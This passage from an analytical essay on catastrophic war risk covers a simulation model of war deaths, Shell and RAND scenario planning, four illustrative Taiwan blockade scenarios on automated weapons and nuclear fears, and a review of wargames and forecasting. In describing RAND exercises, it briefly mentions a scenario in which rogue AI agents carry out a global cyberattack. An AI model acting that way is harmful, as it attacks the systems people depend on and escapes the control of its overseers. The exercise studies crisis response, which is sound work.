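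That pattern comes from battle deaths in wars without nuclear exchanges, so the threat model needs a separate branch for nuclear war. If 10% of great-power wars became large nuclear wars, and 80% of those nuclear wars killed at least ten million people, the share of great-power wars with that many deaths would rise from 8.7% to about 16%. About half of the wars in that share would be nuclear.

The same causes may also affect both the number of wars and their size. Automated responses, for example, could make confrontations harder to contain and the resulting wars grow faster. If the exponent for war sizes fell to 1.43 while the yearly rate of wars tripled, non-nuclear wars with at least ten million deaths would become nearly five times as common, compared with three times if only the rate changed.

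An analyst can combine all of this in a simulation. In each run, the analyst randomly draws the shared causes, such as how much decision time AI removes, and then the inputs that depend on them. The analyst then calculates the yearly rate of wars and draws the number of wars and the size of each. The estimated risk is the share of 100,000 runs, each covering 50 years, with at least one war that kills more than ten million people. The fixed relations stay the same in every run, except those that may depend on human pace, for which some runs use the alternative version.

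The results are more useful as the chances of passing several death tolls, such as one million, ten million and 100 million, than as an average, because the average depends heavily on the assumed maximum death toll. That assumption hardly affects the estimated frequency of wars that kill at least ten million people.

A model built on the path from small wars to great-power war also leaves out catastrophic wars that involve no great power. Kempkey and colleagues treat the direct harm of smaller conflicts as a background assumption. They include conflict between India and Pakistan in this group, but both countries have nuclear weapons and fought each other in 2025. A nuclear war between them could kill tens of millions of people even if every great power stayed out, so the model should give it a separate yearly rate and distribution of deaths.

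## Scenario analysis with fixed and uncertain elements

A probability model can estimate how often catastrophic wars might happen, but a leader in a crisis also needs to know how that crisis could develop and what she could do about it. Planners use scenarios for this. A scenario is a consistent account of one way a situation could unfold, and they usually write several that share a starting point.

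### Predetermined elements at Shell

The best-known version of the method comes from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the early 1970s. In *Scenarios*, Pierre Wack (1985) describes how his planning team arrived at it after several failed attempts.

Shell's French company tried scenario analysis in 1970. Its planners did not know how much natural gas France would have or whether the government would open up the oil market. They combined two possible answers to each question into four scenarios. All four were reasonable, but they led only to obvious strategies that contradicted one another. A later set for the whole company covered oil taxes, growth and rival fuels, and it left top managers equally unsure what to do.

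Wack decided that the planners had listed what was uncertain without working out what was already settled. He used the term predetermined elements for events that have happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences are still to come. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for instance, the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that. Every scenario should include the predetermined elements, and the scenarios should differ in how the critical uncertainties, the unknowns that matter most to the decision, turn out.

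The flood forecast depends on an event, the rain, and on a fixed relation, how fast water moves down the river. Scenarios about war need both, but most of the fixed elements in war are relations, because few events determine what happens next as firmly as rain does.

Wack's team looked for the predetermined elements in the oil market by asking what each of the main producing and consuming countries would want. They compared the producers' reserves with their ability to spend the income, and concluded that no country had plenty of both. Saudi Arabia had huge reserves but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had little reason to keep raising output. Demand was growing fast in the United States, Europe and Japan. The team therefore considered a jump in prices predetermined, but not its date, its size or how governments would respond.

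In 1972 Shell's planners presented six scenarios. Three assumed an oil disruption in 1975 and differed in how the world dealt with it. The other three showed managers what would have to happen to avoid one. The most optimistic required "three miracles": large discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to pump as much as consumers wanted, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of finding enough oil. If there were five regions with independent chances, the probability of all five succeeding would be about 1 in 400, before accounting for the other two miracles.

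The price shock came in October 1973, two years earlier than in the scenarios. By then Shell's planners were treating a disruption as certain. They had also added "phantom" scenarios in which it came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much the company would regret preparing too early.

### Assumption-based planning

Wack's team began with the outside world, whereas RAND researchers working for the US Army began with the Army's own plans. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out five steps:

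1. List the important assumptions. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly should it prove false.
2. Find the vulnerable ones. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show a change in how vulnerable an assumption is.
4. Define shaping actions, which help an assumption to hold or, if its failure would be welcome, to fail.
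5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails.

The researchers found 23 assumptions in a draft of the Army's future doctrine, but the Army had stated only 15 of them. One unstated assumption was that American long-range weapons would be effective. If they weren't, the doctrine would have serious problems. The assumption that the Army would fight alongside allies was not important in this sense, because the Army would operate in much the same way without them. In a 2002 book of the same title, Dewar wrote that planners should worry about assumptions that are "load-bearing" and vulnerable.

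The same steps work for a plan to escort merchant ships through a blockade. The planners expect both governments to be able to stop a clash at sea, though they may never have written this down. This assumption becomes vulnerable if warships and drones start returning fire without human approval. A signpost would be a navy changing its rules to allow this. A shaping action would be an agreement between the navies to keep human approval. A hedge would be keeping aircraft carriers out of range so that one exchange of fire could not draw them in. Dewar and colleagues warn that an opponent may fake a signpost. For example, a navy could easily announce one rule and program another into its ships.

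For advanced AI in general, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States give priority to measures that avoid a strategic disaster whatever course the technology takes.

### A blockade of Taiwan

China claims Taiwan, and its military has simulated a blockade of the island in exercises since 2022. *Lights Out?* (2025), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists a joint blockade as one of five kinds of campaign in Chinese military doctrine. The scenario below assumes that China stops most ships from reaching Taiwan and that the United States must decide how to respond.

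Four features stay the same in every version:

- **Contested aims.** China wants control of the island, while Taiwan and the United States want to prevent China from taking it by force.
- **Private information.** No government knows how much the others would sacrifice, and each has reasons to exaggerate.
- **Friction.** Orders arrive late, crews misidentify ships and databases are out of date.
- **A heavy tail.** Most clashes stay small, but one could grow into an enormous war.

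Similar crises ended very differently in an earlier series of CSIS games about an invasion of Taiwan, reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2024). In twelve games the Chinese team faced defeat on the island, and in seven of these it recommended using nuclear weapons. Of those seven games, three ended in global nuclear war, three with China holding part of Taiwan, and one with a return to the prewar situation.

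The blockade also creates a predetermined element much like Wack's rain. If Taiwan had fuel for 30 days and half of its usual deliveries got through, its stocks would run out after 60 days unless it cut consumption. Every government would know roughly when that would happen and plan around it.

The scenarios differ in how much of the response to an attack is left to machines, without human approval, and in whether each side believes its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. Delegation matters because policy may be able to control escalation only when events move at human speed. Each side's belief about its nuclear forces affects how its leaders react to an alarm.

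Suppose the blockade leads to ten armed incidents. Each has a 1% chance of becoming a major battle if people approve every shot, and a 5% chance if machines respond alone. A major battle leads to nuclear use 2% of the time if both sides trust their nuclear forces, and 15% of the time if either side does not. These invented numbers illustrate how the two uncertainties combine. Wack later regretted that Shell had used too many scenarios (six) and had not given them proper names, so this section uses four and names each after what drives it.

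| Scenario | Response at sea | Belief about nuclear forces | Chance of a major battle | Chance of nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long siege | People approve each shot | Both sides feel safe | 10% | 0.2% |
| Runaway clash | Machines respond alone | Both sides feel safe | 40% | 0.8% |
| Nervous siege | People approve each shot | At least one side fears a first strike | 10% | 1.4% |
| Blind battle | Machines respond alone | At least one side fears a first strike | 40% | 6% |

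In the **long siege** scenario, captains who meet a hostile ship call headquarters, and most incidents end with a protest. As weeks pass, each government learns how much hardship the others will accept, which may help them find a settlement. A leader can still send convoys, offer talks or partly lift the blockade in exchange for a concession. The signs of this scenario are slow responses to small incidents, working hotlines, and submarines on normal patrols. But even a slow crisis can escalate. Overt Defense's *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (2025) reports that teams on both sides of CSIS's blockade games were mostly reluctant to escalate but did so anyway. At the higher levels of escalation, the United States lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships.

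**Runaway clash.** A Chinese drone boat comes too close to a convoy, and an escort's automated defences sink it. Missile batteries on the coast identify the escort as an attacker and fire. Hundreds of people are dead before either leader hears about it. In this scenario, a larger share of responses needs no human approval, which makes a major battle about four times as likely. Because neither leader fears for her nuclear forces, both can risk ordering a pause, switching their weapons to manual control and exchanging records of what happened. The pause will work only if the forces have practised it, since a weapon cut off by jamming may never receive the order. Early signs would include exercises in which unmanned vessels fire without contacting headquarters, and minor incidents in which return fire comes within seconds.

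In the **nervous siege**, people still approve every shot at sea, so a major battle is no more likely than in the long siege. But Chinese leaders now believe, rightly or wrongly, that American AI can find their missile launchers and submarines. They send launchers out of their bases to protect them, and American analysts take this as preparation for an attack. A false alarm is now much more likely to lead to a launch. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, warns that AI-assisted warning may also leave governments around the Taiwan Strait less time to consult one another.

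An American president could reduce this fear by keeping submarine-hunting aircraft away from Chinese missile submarines and not attacking radars or command posts that China may also use for its nuclear forces. Neither step would require abandoning Taiwan. Signs of a nervous siege include launchers leaving their bases, submarines putting to sea together, and officials boasting about what their sensors can find.

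**Blind battle.** The automated battle destroys radars and communications in its first hour. A government that already feared a first strike can't tell whether it lost them by chance or because the strike has begun. The chance of nuclear use is about 31 times as high as in the long siege, since a major battle is 4.2 times as likely and 7.5 times as likely to lead to nuclear use. This estimate could be too low, because the battle itself would increase the fear of a first strike. Once the battle had started, a leader could do little beyond halting all attacks near nuclear forces and saying so on any communication line that still worked. The useful decisions, such as requiring human approval for any attack on targets linked to nuclear forces, have to be made before the battle. The clearest sign of this scenario would be a country connecting its automated weapons to the sensors that warn of a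 nuclear attack while putting its nuclear forces on alert.

The four scenarios are not equally likely, and the two uncertainties affect each other. According to a summary of Wack's papers by Future Screening (2015), a single variable never moves alone in the real world. If high delegation had a 40% chance and fear about nuclear forces an independent 30% chance, the conditions for a blind battle would exist 12% of the time. But a government that fears for its forces has a reason to automate its defences. If fear raised the chance of high delegation to 70%, while the overall chance of high delegation stayed at 40%, those conditions would exist 21% of the time. The chance of nuclear use across all four scenarios would then rise from about 1.3% to 1.6%.

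### Exercises with officials and experts

RAND Europe's 2024 study for the British government was an early attempt to decide which risks from military AI mattered most. In one month, Black and colleagues reviewed about 200 sources and interviewed more than 50 officials and experts. Their list of the most critical issues included AI's effects on escalation and nuclear stability. Because they did not run a game, they could not observe how anyone would act in a crisis.

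In later RAND exercises, people played through crisis scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most mental work. By October 2025, RAND had run 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios. Girven, a member of the team, puts the total at more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players per session.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six of these sessions, in which players advised the American president after learning that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announced that it had passed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for government help. Players who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing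 normal government procedures. Those who worried more about AI safety were more willing to seek an understanding with China, even if the United States gave up some of its lead.

This fits the argument that fear of a power shift makes states more willing to take risks. But these beliefs were not randomly assigned, so players who already favoured tough policies may also have been readier to believe in a lasting advantage. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another RAND scenario, in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions, involving 119 people, of a RAND scenario about a pandemic from an AI-designed virus.

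In a simulated AI crisis, European officials had trouble deciding when the crisis had begun. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with a fictional AI model that the government had helped to fund. In the second turn, an equally capable model became available for anyone to download, so the government could no longer rely on its influence over one company. Without agreed thresholds, players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They asked for thresholds set in advance, which are close to what Dewar and colleagues call signposts.

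In July 2026, CSIS ran *Red Kraken*, a game set in summer 2027 with Taiwan under an effective quarantine. Members of two US House committees played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations played Beijing. Each side divided tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software, and won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than the other side. According to Defense One (2026), players also had to decide whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse.

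The agent first focused on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. It then added attacks on logistics software and IT services, and in its last move targeted the data that AI systems use to schedule cargo. Convoy planners should therefore allow for the possibility that American ports may not be able to load ships on time.

The rules may explain much of the agent's success, because the lawmakers set up their defences first and the agent then responded. For example, if each side had 20 tokens and the defenders put two on every target, an attacker could put five on each of four targets and win all four. CSIS considers the agent effective at mimicking Beijing, but one game can't show how Chinese leaders would act in a new crisis. CSIS, which is well placed to run games of this kind, also recommends that Congress pay for more of them.

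Other exercises have looked at nuclear weapons. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* describes a one-day workshop in April 2025 at which more than 60 officials and experts discussed AI in nuclear command systems. In March 2026, American, Japanese and Taiwanese institutes published *Nuclear Escalation Control in a Taiwan Strait Crisis* (Yamamoto, Lai and colleagues, 2026), an exercise on Chinese coercion and nuclear signalling.

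The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, ran an exercise that introduced nuclear escalation three weeks into a war over Taiwan in 2030. Keay and Peters (2026) report in *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* that China's advantage in shorter-range nuclear weapons limited what the United States could do, and that rough parity would have removed this limit. The Heritage Foundation (2026) also concluded that American reluctance to risk escalation led to a conventional defeat. That conclusion comes from this single exercise, which gave China the advantage from the start.

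### Whether scenarios improve decisions

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations completely in 1983. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was, and this group gave estimates about three times as high. The blockade scenarios have the same problem. The drone boat and the coastal missiles make a runaway clash easy to imagine, but such a clash could begin in many other ways, and this particular sequence of events is very unlikely.

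The choice of uncertainties also depends heavily on the planner's judgement. Another planner might have picked Japan's involvement and the length of the blockade, and written four very different scenarios. Ten serious uncertainties make 45 possible pairs. An analyst can partly check how much the choice matters by repeating the exercise with other pairs and seeing which recommendations still hold. Practising a pause in automated fire would probably be useful with most pairs, but advice that appears with only one pair deserves less trust.

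Shell's success is weaker evidence for scenario analysis than its reputation suggests. Shell (2013) wrote that when the oil embargo came, its decision makers "were mentally prepared for the worst". But Wack found that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on the scenarios. Both accounts can be true, since managers can imagine a shock without preparing for it. Shell's scenarios are also famous partly because the shock came, and companies that prepared for shocks that never came get less attention. Most companies that write scenarios find it hard to base effective decisions on them, according to strategy+business.

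Games have also influenced governments. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) credits Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, with helping to turn American policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. The organisers of the Heritage game drew almost the opposite lesson, blaming defeat on too much caution. Both games were memorable, but a game can change minds even if its lesson is wrong.

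Defenders reply that critics judge scenarios by the wrong standard. Harvard Business Review (2013) argues that Shell's kind of planning has "never really been about predicting the future". Wack thought that forecasts fail when people need them most, at turning points. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts for American economic growth in 1982 was 2.1%, but the economy shrank by 1.8%. He thought scenarios should change how managers understand the world, so that they notice such a turn earlier.

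This is a fair answer to the complaint that Shell got the date of the oil shock wrong. But the claim that scenarios improve decisions also needs evidence. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and they judge theirs mainly by whether planners find it useful. Researchers could test the claim by giving some officials scenarios and others an ordinary briefing, then comparing how well each group's plans handle surprises. Randomised crisis games are already practical. *Algorithmic Stability* describes how, in early 2023, CSIS varied what experienced players knew about a rival's use of AI.

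Forecasting tournaments offer another test. Competitors estimate the probability that clearly defined events will happen by a set date, and organisers score the forecasts afterwards. A common score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped run large tournaments for American intelligence, found that some people forecast consistently better than others, and that training and teamwork helped. His earlier work gives less support to scenarios, because experts who worked through several detailed futures often gave them probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

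The two methods work best together. Analysts can use scenarios to identify which signposts matter, and forecasters can turn each signpost into a question, such as whether a navy will let unmanned vessels fire without approval by the end of 2027. If a leader gives the conditions for a blind battle a 12% chance, and then sees a signpost four times as likely under those conditions as otherwise, she should raise the chance to about 35%. Forecasters could build a scored record on such questions within a few years, but not on the step from a major battle to nuclear use, because no war between two nuclear powers has yet gone that far.
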